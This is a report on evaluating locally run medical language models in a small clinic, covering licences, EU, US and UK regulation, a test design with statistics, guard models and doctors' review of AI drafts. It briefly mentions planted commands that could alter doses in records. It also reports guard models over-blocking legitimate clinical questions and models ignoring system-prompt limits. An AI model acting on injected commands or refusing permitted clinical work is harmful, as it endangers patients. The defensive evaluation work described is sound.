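The simplest option is to leave the runtime on its default setting and have doctors walk over to the workstation. This is inconvenient, but it removes almost all of the network risk. Blocking outgoing traffic is the most valuable of the other measures because it works against flaws that nobody has announced yet. However, a planted command can change a dose in the clinic's own records without sending anything out, so the limits on what the model can write are still necessary.

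Independent review and continuous monitoring with automatic shutdown both need an IT department or a contractor on a standing agreement. Bonn's security officer could refuse approval to the people who had built the system, but in a practice of four, the doctor who installed the model will likely also be the one to declare it secure. Paying an outside specialist to review the system for half a day, before it handles any real patient letters, would be a better use of money than buying a faster graphics card.

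## Who is responsible for evaluating a local model

Five parties handle the software before it reaches the clinic's workstation, and each could test something. The table covers the whole chain, including the person who runs the model on a laptop.

| Party | What it knows | What it can test | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data and its own test results | The original weights, before release | Publish some documentation (EU) |
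| Repackager | How it compressed the file and edited the template | The compressed copy against the original | Pass on the licence terms |
| Model hub | What people upload and download | Files, for malware and faulty templates | Act on reports of illegal content (EU) |
| Runtime maker | Default settings and reported bugs | Whether the runtime reproduces the developer's results | Report some security flaws (EU) |
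| Application builder | The app's purpose and system prompt | The finished app, with typical users | Follow medical-device rules if the app has a medical purpose |
| Clinic | Its patients, records and staff | The installed system, on its own letters | Protect data, train staff, and follow device rules if it builds a device |
| Clinician | The patient | One answer, against the record | Meet the professional standard of care |
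| Private user | Their own symptoms and tablets | Very little | Nothing |

The developer can find out things about a model that a clinic never would. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports that, on questions about synthetic patient records, the small first-generation MedGemma scored 67.6 percent and the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size scored 70.9 percent, so the medical training seems to have made the model slightly worse at that task. Google also ran its safety tests without filters, which suits local use because a local copy has none. But the card lists four categories of safety test, and its statement that the results were safe omits one of them, "general medical harms". The test prompts were mostly in English.

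A developer's stated limits may not reach people who get the model from another distributor. Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, a copy of Google's card on a third party's re-upload of the model, warns that MedGemma "has not been evaluated or optimized for multi-turn applications." Ollama's *medgemma1.5:4b-it-bf16* page offers the same model with a one-line command that opens a chat, which becomes multi-turn with the first follow-up question. Neither company has broken a rule. The warning concerns version 1.5, so a clinic that installs MedGemma 2 should check the newer card for a similar one.

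Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that supply runtimes or other software commercially to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and to tell affected users. This duty covers only security flaws, so it does not apply to bugs like the one in vLLM that made a model add up a food order wrongly.

### What MedGemma's licence passes on

Anyone who uses MedGemma accepts Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which states, "You and your users are solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses." Google supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability as far as the law allows. The clinic also agrees to indemnify Google if the clinic's use of the model injures someone. If a patient sued Google over a wrong dose from the workstation, the four doctors might have to pay Google's legal costs.

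The terms also forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably expects that to happen, it can end the licence, and the clinic must then delete every copy. The terms still allow clinical use. The clause is meant to keep Google from being the manufacturer of the finished system, if it has one.

Google reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do this on an offline workstation or to recall a faulty model from one. Google can also change the rules for using a model without changing its weights, because the terms incorporate its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which it may update.

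On its developer page, Google Research describes MedGemma's reading of medical images as not yet "clinical-grade" and tells developers to validate the model for each intended use. It adds that changes to the prompt "require the same level of validation as any other type of adaptation." By that standard, a clinic that adds one line to its system prompt would need to validate the model again. The advice is sound, but it assumes the reader has a software team. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* likewise offers the model as a "starting point for developers", meaning people who build products with it, but at a clinic that role falls to whichever doctor installed the model.

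The ordinary Gemma 4 has simpler terms. Its Apache 2.0 licence also disclaims warranties and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate, but it doesn't require them to indemnify Google for ordinary use. The clinic would avoid the indemnity risk by choosing this model, but it would still have to do all the testing.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the exemption for people using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". An individual who runs a model for personal use therefore has no duties under the Act, while a clinic is at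 least a deployer.

Google is the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such providers must produce technical documentation for authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties to provide technical documentation and information for companies. Gemma 4 probably qualifies for this exemption, but MedGemma probably doesn't, since its terms restrict how people may use it and Google's *Frequently asked questions* call such models "open-weight, not open-source." So Google probably has to provide more information about MedGemma than about Gemma 4, but it doesn't have to test whether either model gives safe advice.

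Duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. MedGemma 2 26B has 3.8 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3.8 billion) ≈ 440 trillion tokens

That is many times more text than developers are known to use. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but only if it is comparable to the most advanced ones. The duty will very rarely apply to a model that fits on the workstation.

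Fine-tuning is just as unlikely to make the clinic the provider of a new model. The Commission's threshold for that is one third of the compute used to train the original. Mansuri and colleagues fine-tuned their brain-bleed model in 99 minutes on one card, which would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations even at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Commission generally treats models as general-purpose from 10²³ operations, and a third of that is more than 5,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning run.

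Changing a system's purpose doesn't require training the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk becomes its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, warns operators to anticipate this when they move a system into a high-risk area. One line in the system prompt asking for diagnoses could be enough to make the four doctors the provider, if the resulting system counts as a medical device that requires outside certification.

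But the EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains this rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028. The earlier date was August 2, 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients.

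Systems already in service by then stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that installs a diagnostic assistant in 2027 and never updates it could avoid the rules indefinitely. This gives clinics a reason not to update their models, even though outdated models are one of the main risks of running AI locally.

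Under the Omnibus, a new provider can also ask the original provider for documentation, known failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider avoids this duty if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts. Makers of free open-source tools, which would include llama.cpp, are exempt from that requirement. Makers of general-purpose models are not, though Google seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement with a four-doctor clinic.

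The hospital in Bonn decided that it was a deployer. Nowak and colleagues had defined the system's purpose as text support for radiology, without autonomous clinical decisions. But a regulator could reasonably consider the hospital a provider, because it built a complete system around bare weights and the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. For now this matters little, since a provider whose system isn't high-risk has few duties beyond some transparency rules.

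The Act requires little of the clinic today. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but they do not have to guarantee a result. Before that, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### When a model becomes a medical device

Medical-device law is the most likely source of a duty to test. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its labels, instructions and advertising show that its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment therefore helps keep the model outside the regulation, even if many people use it for those purposes. But a company that builds the same weights into an app for diagnosing patients is a manufacturer. Software that informs decisions about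 diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess it.

A health institution can make a device for its own patients without a notified body. It still has to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, publish a declaration and review its experience with the device. It may not pass the device on to another organization, and it has to justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The European Commission proposed loosening these conditions in December 2025. A practice of four doctors can count as a health institution, but this is a lot of paperwork for a practice with no IT department.

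It is unclear when using a model becomes making a device. A doctor who types "what could this be?" into a general chat program is using the model. A practice that connects the model to its records and adds a "Suggest diagnosis" button looks much more like a manufacturer. A practice whose four doctors share a saved prompt is somewhere in between.

The AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk only if it needs certification by an outside organization, called a notified body. A device that a clinic builds for its own use doesn't need this certification, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category. It would then face lighter rules than a commercial product that specialists had tested for months.

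Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device rules date from 2002. Devices that a hospital makes and uses within the same legal entity generally fall outside those rules, without having to meet the EU's list of conditions. But England's National Health Service (NHS) has a duty that the EU lacks. Its clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires an organization that deploys a health IT system to identify and log hazards and write a safety case, with a qualified clinician in charge, whether or not the software is a medical device. Of the rules discussed here, this standard comes closest to requiring a clinic to evaluate its local model. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools, software that generates summaries is also likely to be a medical device.

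### The rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals, provided that it doesn't analyze medical images and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

Language models fit the exclusion badly because they don't reliably stick to one kind of advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3 in a 2025 study described by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave the models examples of answers that would keep them outside the device rules and repeated every input five times. The models still gave device-like advice, especially in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended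 oxygen, and Llama 3 also suggested placing an intravenous line. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance the study relied on, so some of these answers might now fall outside the device rules. The study is still good evidence that a system prompt doesn't reliably confine a model to its stated purpose.

Meta or Google doesn't automatically become a medical device manufacturer when its model gives the kind of answers a medical device would, because the FDA looks at what the maker intends. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for their own practice are also exempt from registering with the FDA, and therefore from notifying it before use. The agency would probably never examine a clinic's workstation running such a model.

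The privacy law HIPAA requires a clinic to analyze risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic patient data. The clinic should therefore consider whether the model could change a dose in the records, but HIPAA doesn't require it to measure how often the model's summaries leave out an allergy.

A 2024 federal rule against discrimination applies more directly to a model's answers. It requires clinics that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Nearly every referral letter gives the patient's age and sex, so the rule could cover a model that reads one to suggest treatment. The previous administration issued the rule, so a clinic should check that it is still in force.

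Malpractice law applies after an injury. A court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, and relying on the model's output is unlikely to be much of a defense. Courts have decided few cases about AI, and nobody knows whether competent practice will come to include testing a model before using it. The standard depends partly on what other doctors do, so if most practices run untested models, a doctor who does the same may look reasonable.

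### Compensation after an injury

The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The harm can include medically recognized psychological damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, so Google's "as is" clause wouldn't defeat such a claim.

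The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who compresses Gemma 4 and gives the file away is probably exempt. If a company builds that file into an app it sells, the company is liable for defects in the file as well as in the app. Google would find it hard to claim the exemption for MedGemma, because the model isn't open-source and Google promotes it to paying cloud customers.

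Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, six days before the cutoff. Someone harmed by a copy downloaded in those six days would probably have to rely on the previous directive, from 1985. Lawyers still dispute whether software is a product under that directive. It is uncertain whether a copy downloaded in January will count as newly placed on the market.

Liability gives companies a reason to test, but it only works if somebody sues. The laptop user may hold the only record of the conversation, and would have to show that the answer, rather than the illness, caused the harm. If the user dies, the family may never learn that there was a conversation.

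### The workstation and the laptop

The table shows who has a specific duty to evaluate the model's answers before anyone relies on them. It leaves out data-protection checks and the doctors' general duty of care, which apply to every use in the clinic.

| Use | EU | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated allergy in a letter | Nobody | Nobody | The clinic, if it works for the NHS |
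| Summarizing a referral letter | The clinic, if the software counts as a device | Probably nobody | The clinic, if it works for the NHS |
| A "Suggest diagnosis" button | The clinic, as maker of an in-house device | Probably nobody, apart from the discrimination rule | The clinic, if it works for the NHS |
| Asking about a cold remedy on a laptop | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The clinic has the most intensive duties, though it has the least expertise in testing AI. The companies with that expertise have mostly arranged to avoid these duties. Even so, the clinic's patients have a doctor who is accountable for mistakes.

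The laptop user has no such protection. Google has to document the general-purpose model. The repackager has to pass on the terms, and the runtime maker may have to report security flaws. The app makes no medical claims, so its builder isn't a device manufacturer. None of them has to test the model's answers to someone who takes an antidepressant, has a cold and has felt low for weeks.

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave private use alone. Checking what people ask their own computers would be intrusive and mostly impossible, and nobody tests whether readers of a medical handbook draw the right conclusions either. But unlike a handbook, which an editor can check in full before it goes on sale, a model writes a new answer for each user that no one has read.

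How the law treats an app also depends heavily on how its builder advertises it. If the builder marketed the laptop app as a medicine checker, it would probably need assessment by a notified body in Europe and might need FDA review in the US. An app with the same weights marketed as a general assistant needs neither. A builder who knows that users ask about drugs therefore has a reason not to mention or test that use.

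### Who should do the testing

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Under these three principles, the developer should do a substantial share of the evaluation, because it controls the training, can easily foresee that people will ask a chatbot about their health, and gains customers and reputation from the release. One good test by the developer also benefits everyone who downloads the model, including people who would never test it themselves.

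A company with a duty to test medical uses could forbid them in its licence, but people would still ask the model about their medication. Google has already worded its terms carefully to avoid being classed as a manufacturer. The duty would also burden universities and volunteers, who might stop releasing models. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require companies above a certain size to publish test results for a few situations that will certainly arise, such as an overdose or a user who insists on a false claim about a drug. They would have to test the compressed files they release, even if their licences forbid medical use.

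It makes sense for deployers to evaluate anything that depends on the clinic's own letters, language and patients, which Google can't see. But a rule can't give a clinic of four doctors the skills of a hospital's IT, legal and data-protection departments. The doctors would probably download a form, tick the boxes and file it, leaving the clinic with a document that looks like evidence of safety. A duty on deployers also doesn't help individuals who run the model on their own laptops.

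Shared testing would make better use of scarce skills. Suppose a proper evaluation takes 40 hours and 1,000 clinics want the same model. Separate evaluations would take 40,000 hours in total, but if one body evaluated the model and each clinic spent four hours checking its own installation, the total would be 4,040. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already run downloaded weights, although their published tests of open models have focused on subjects such as cyberattacks.

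However, the body would have to keep up with many combinations. Ten popular models, each in four compressed formats and on three runtimes, make 120 combinations, and new versions and system prompts would add more. The body could test only the most common ones, and a clinic with a slightly different setup might wrongly assume that the results applied to it. The body would also need funding, and if developers provided it, the testers would depend on the companies they grade.

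Another proposal would match the amount of checking to the clinical risk. Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues set out four tiers in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in 2026. Explaining asthma to a patient or scheduling appointments is low-risk and needs approved prompts and human sign-off. Summarizing records and answering drug questions are moderate-risk and need a clinician to confirm each output and the clinic to keep logs. Individual treatment recommendations are high-risk and need formal validation and approval from several disciplines. Mohammad and colleagues strongly discourage routine use of models for tasks in the critical tier, which includes autonomous diagnosis and mental health chatbots without a clinician.

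This is the most usable of the proposals for the clinic. The doctors could start with summaries and add the diagnosis button later or not at all. But it relies on clinicians to regulate themselves, and in a practice of four, the people who want the button also decide which tier it belongs to.

The tiers work much less well for a general chatbot, because a single message can span more than one tier. The laptop user's question about a cold remedy is a drug query, which falls in the moderate tier, but their remark about feeling low moves the same message toward the critical tier. A clinic's software can limit staff to approved tasks, while a bare model on a laptop accepts whatever the person types. The moderate tier also depends on a clinician confirming the answer, and the laptop user has no clinician to do this.

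Weissman suggests letting regulators authorize general decision support as a whole instead of one use at a time. That would fit the technology better, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses. He also suggests separate rules for clinicians and bystanders, since it is useful to tell an untrained person to start CPR but not to place an intravenous line.

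The best division is probably for developers to test what is the same in every copy of a model, for a shared body to test the most popular compressed files and runtimes, and for clinics to check their own letters and prompts. Private users would benefit only from the tests by developers and the shared body, while clinics at least have doctors who can catch some of the errors. If governments can require only one new thing, it should therefore be published tests of how small models that fit on a laptop handle crises and medication questions.

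## How a small clinic or an individual can test and monitor a model

The four doctors can test their workstation's model on one job, but they can't establish that it is safe in general. Summarizing referral letters is the obvious first choice because they bought the machine for it and there is little published evidence on it. A reasonable test takes two doctors about ten hours each, and its value depends heavily on decisions they make before they see any of the model's answers.

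### Setting up the test

The doctors first write down the permitted use, for example "summarizing English referral letters of up to ten pages for a doctor who also checks the medication and allergy lists." Any other use, such as suggesting a diagnosis, needs its own test. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains a fill-in policy with checkboxes for allowed and prohibited uses, and a small practice can use the same format.

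They then record exactly what they are testing: the checksum of the model file, the runtime and its version, the chat template, the system prompt, the temperature and the context window. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* is a useful example because it gives the software version, the output limit and the prompts.

The test letters should come from the clinic's own files. Taking every tenth letter from last year gives a more representative sample than picking memorable ones. The doctors can add a separate set of 20 or 30 difficult letters, such as ones that list two doses of the same drug or mention an allergy only once, on page six. Difficult letters expose faults quickly, but the error rate on them can't be used to estimate the error rate in a normal week.

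The doctors should test the model on copies of the letters and keep it disconnected from the live record system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI replies to patients, recommends an isolated environment because connecting an unfinished tool to live records can damage the data.

Next, the doctors define a critical error as one that could seriously harm a patient if a doctor relied on the summary. The definition has to cover omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) criticizes existing safety benchmarks for measuring the risks of what models write but not of what they leave out. In an older study of GPT-4's draft replies to patients, reported by Mass General Brigham, 7.1 percent of drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6 percent could have led to death. The usual reason was that the draft didn't tell the patient to get care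 urgently.

For summaries of referral letters, the list of critical errors might include getting a drug or dose wrong, or leaving out an allergy, a suicide attempt, or an instruction to repeat a scan within two weeks. The doctors should write the list before the test, because it is easy to excuse an error after seeing how good the rest of the summary is.

### Scoring the answers

The doctors should score the summaries without knowing who or what wrote each one. This works best for comparing two models, or an old and a new version of one model. It works less well for comparing a model with a colleague, because the specialists in the study by Buhr et al. could nearly always tell which answers came from a machine.

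A fair comparison also gives every model the same input. In Microsoft Community Hub's *Where Should the LLM Sit?*, a developer gave three small models on a laptop the same 180 sets of findings and possible diseases. Phi-4-mini returned a complete, correctly formatted ranking all 180 times, typically in about a second, but it put the right disease first in 52.8 percent of cases. Qwen3-8B took about 18 seconds and did so in 61.7 percent. A clinic that checked only whether the output looked complete could choose the less accurate model.

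Two doctors should score each summary and then discuss their disagreements, because with only one scorer, the result would depend noticeably on who that was. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists rated the severity of 94 messages from people who might be in distress. The two chose the same level for 59 messages and were within one level of each other for 89.

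Having another model do the scoring would cut most of the time required, but models are unreliable judges of safety. Lyu and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether chatbot replies followed a rule about crisis contacts. Of 65 replies that already contained a contact, the model flagged 55 as needing one. The same model did much better on a narrow factual question. When they asked it whether those 55 replies contained a contact, it answered correctly for 54.

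*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two models as judges of other models' replies. The judges' scores for excessive refusal correlated almost perfectly (0.99, where 1 is perfect), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36. Results were better in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, where a model's ratings of answers to surgical patients came close to physicians' ratings, although, according to the paper, such judges may be less reliable on safety-sensitive questions. The clinic could use a model to decide which summaries to read first, but the doctors should still read them all.

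### What a clean test proves

Suppose the doctors find no critical errors in *n* summaries. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Summaries with no critical error | Upper bound on the error rate | Time for one reviewer at two minutes each |
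|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1 hour |
| 60 | about 5% | 2 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 hours |

The bound on the error rate falls slowly as the clinic tests more cases. The clinic can manage 300 cases, but 3,000 would take one doctor two and a half working weeks. An error that occurs in 0.6 percent of cases, the rate of potentially fatal drafts from GPT-4, would have about a 16 percent chance of never appearing in 300 cases.

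One critical error in 300 summaries raises the upper bound on the critical error rate to about 1.6 percent. That may be acceptable if a doctor reads the original letter anyway, but not if the summary replaces it.

The formula also requires cases that are independent and representative. Ten questions about each of 30 letters don't make 300 independent cases, because a badly scanned letter can spoil all ten answers. If every letter came from the same hospital, the result wouldn't apply to letters from other hospitals.

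The doctors also need a stopping rule. A simple one is to stop at the first critical error, look for the cause, change something and start again with new letters. The doctors then spend little time on a bad model. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the first error appears after 20 letters on average.

But a pass is weaker evidence if the doctors repeat the test until the model succeeds. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 letters without an error. If the doctors keep changing the system prompt without improving anything, the chance of at least one error-free run rises to 14 percent after three attempts and about 40 percent after ten. They should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, perhaps three, and give up on that use if the model fails them all.

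### Checking live answers and retesting

Once the doctors start using the model, they should check a random sample of real summaries. Checking ten a week takes one doctor 20 minutes. If a change raised the critical error rate to 5 percent, these checks would have a 40 percent chance of catching a critical error in the first week and about a 95 percent chance within six weeks.

The sample has to be random because complaints miss too much, as the hospital in Brussels found. If the clinic deletes chats after 30 days, someone has to draw the sample before then. The doctors should also agree in advance that after even one critical error in live use, they will suspend live use until they understand the cause.

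Any change to the recorded setup calls for a retest, but a practice of four can't realistically spend ten hours scoring summaries after every monthly runtime update. As a compromise, it can keep 60 letters with agreed correct summaries, including the difficult ones, and spend two hours on them after each routine update. It can then save the full test for a new model, template or task.

Even if a model makes no errors on 60 ordinary letters, its true error rate could still be 5 percent. The fixed set also stops being a useful test if someone adjusts the prompt until the model gets those particular letters right.

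### Guard models that run locally

A guard model only labels text, and the surrounding program determines what happens next. Several guard models are small enough to run alongside the main model. Llama Guard 3 1B, for example, has about a billion parameters and takes roughly half a gigabyte when quantized to 4 bits.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guards on 1,100 harmful medical requests, such as how to poison someone without detection, and 1,000 ordinary medical exam questions. The researchers work at universities and weren't testing a guard of their own.

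| Guard | Harmful requests blocked (of 1,100) | Exam questions blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI's hosted moderation service | 506 | 2 |

The table gives counts because two of the paper's percentages don't match the counts. The paper reports that ShieldGemma blocked 98.5 percent of harmful requests, but 1,044 of 1,100 is 94.9 percent.

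The three local guards caught nearly all the harmful requests, but how much they help depends on the model they protect. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 1.6 percent of these requests. Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1 percent, or about 16 fewer unsafe answers. It also cut the model's score for safe, useful guidance on those requests from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because a block message replaced almost every reply. For someone asking about a deliberate overdose, the block would have removed the advice to get help along with any dangerous details.

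Guards can also block legitimate clinical questions. Llama Guard blocked one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in a dying patient, and another about how to prevent sedatives from suppressing breathing in intensive care. *RELIANCE* (2026) found that when the larger Llama Guard 3 8B flagged replies about reproductive health, it mostly labeled them "specialized advice", a category that could cover almost any useful medical answer. A clinic that installs this guard should turn that category off.

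Newer guards still often flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 18 to 29 percent of harmless test items, while the paper's own guard flagged 9.8 percent. The test used general content in six languages, and its makers had an interest in their own guard doing well.

False alarms can be much more common in some languages than in others. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard model for Polish, reports that more than 92 percent of the Polish texts that Llama Guard 3 1B flagged were safe.

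### False alarms when danger is rare

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms if few messages are dangerous. Suppose patients send the clinic 1,000 messages, of which 10 are dangerous. A guard with 90 percent sensitivity catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and one with 95 percent specificity correctly passes 95 percent of the rest:

10 × 0.90 = 9 caught, so 1 missed

990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms

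Staff would have to read 59 flagged messages to find nine dangerous ones, so only about 15 percent of the alarms would be real.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity and specificity on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 everyday health messages. The table applies its results to the same 1,000 patient messages.

| Filter | Dangerous messages caught | Missed | False alarms |
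|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical guard above | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| NVIDIA's open-weight guard | 8 | 2 | 242 |
| OpenAI's hosted moderation service | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Verily's own filter | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Most of the researchers work for Verily, the health company that makes the last filter, so its figures need independent confirmation. The test was also fairly easy because 91 percent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The laptop user's passing mention of low mood would be harder to detect.

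The action a guard's alarm triggers matters as much as the guard's accuracy. Fifty false alarms are tolerable if each only moves a message up the queue or adds a helpline number below a reply, but people will turn the guard off if each one blocks an answer. The four doctors don't need a guard when the model summarizes letters, because it wouldn't notice an allergy missing from a summary. They might reasonably use one to put urgent patient messages first, as long as staff still read the whole queue.

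Clinicians can also write the rules for checking a model's replies. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a model answers factual questions about a message and its reply, and a text search looks for the numbers 911 and 988. Fixed rules then decide whether to keep the reply, add a referral or replace it. One rule is that a reply must never give a dose for a medication it names. Anyone can trace a decision to a rule and a fact.

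However, the system treats anything uncertain as dangerous. It flagged 48 percent of non-crisis messages as crises, compared with 28 percent for the model acting as a judge. After one revision, it blocked replies to 16 percent of harmless but sensitive prompts, up from 6 percent.

### Can a model check its own answers?

Repeating a question and comparing the answers can reveal some errors, but it multiplies the computing time. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster check for models that run locally. For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers fine-tuned the model so that a simple formula could estimate from those numbers the chance that an answer is right.

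The model first answers directly. If the estimate is too low, it reasons at length and answers again. If the estimate is still too low, the system withholds the answer and passes the question to a person. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a data-center card, this method averaged 33 seconds per MedQA exam question, compared with 81 seconds when the model always reasoned first. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85.7 and 86.2 percent respectively.

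The system passed 8.7 percent of the questions to a person, which removed 32 percent of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get about 143 wrong. The system would withhold 87 answers, about 46 of them wrong and 41 right. About 97 wrong answers would still reach the user, more than one in ten of all answers delivered.

That is a real improvement for very little extra computing, but the remaining answers still need checking. The test used only multiple-choice questions, whereas a referral letter can be summarized acceptably in many ways. The method also requires fine-tuning the model on questions with known answers, which a clinic of four is unlikely to do. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training.

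A simpler check suits the clinic better. The system prompt can require the model to quote the sentence that supports each dose or allergy, and a short script can search the letter for those exact words. If the sentence isn't there, the script adds a warning to the summary. This catches invented quotations reliably, but it can't catch an allergy that the model left out.

### Retrieval from trusted guidelines

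With retrieval, the model works from a document instead of relying on what it learned in training. Software splits the clinic's chosen guidelines into passages, finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and puts them in the model's context window. The clinic can replace an outdated guideline without changing the model, and the doctor can read the passage an answer is based on.

Google's score of over 94 percent for MedGemma 2 applies only when the model has the right document. If the search finds the right passage for 85 percent of questions and the model answers 94 percent of those correctly, about 80 percent of all questions get a correct answer based on the guideline.

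The laptop prototype described on Microsoft Community Hub had this kind of failure. Its software narrowed 12 diseases to a shorter list before the model ranked them, and in five of 264 cases it dropped the right disease, so no model could have ranked it. The clinic should therefore test the search separately, with perhaps 50 questions for which the doctors already know the right page.

Alkiek and colleagues mention retrieval as another way to use computing time on hard questions, but they didn't test it. There is little direct evidence of how much retrieval improves safety on a small clinic's machine.

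### Do doctors catch the errors?

Most plans for using AI in a clinic, including this one, rely on a doctor to catch the model's errors, but the evidence on how well this works is discouraging.

In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained deliberate errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

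Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

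There were errors in 4 of 18 drafts in one experiment and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the other, far more than a good system would produce. Doctors who see an error only once a month may well become less alert than the doctors in these studies.

If 2 percent of the model's summaries contain a critical error and the doctors miss two thirds of them, about 13 errors per 1,000 summaries get through, compared with 20 without review. Review at that miss rate is still worth having, but it falls far short of the near-complete protection that "a doctor checks everything" suggests.

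The clinic's own test has the same weakness, because scorers also miss errors. The doctors can measure how many they miss by having a colleague plant ten known errors in extra summaries. If the scorers find six, they are catching about 60 percent, so 300 clean summaries count as only about 180 and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 1.7 percent.

Making answers easier to check should help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also notes that having the system explain its reasoning doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers. For the clinic, a highlighted sentence from the original letter is probably more useful than the model's explanation of its answer.

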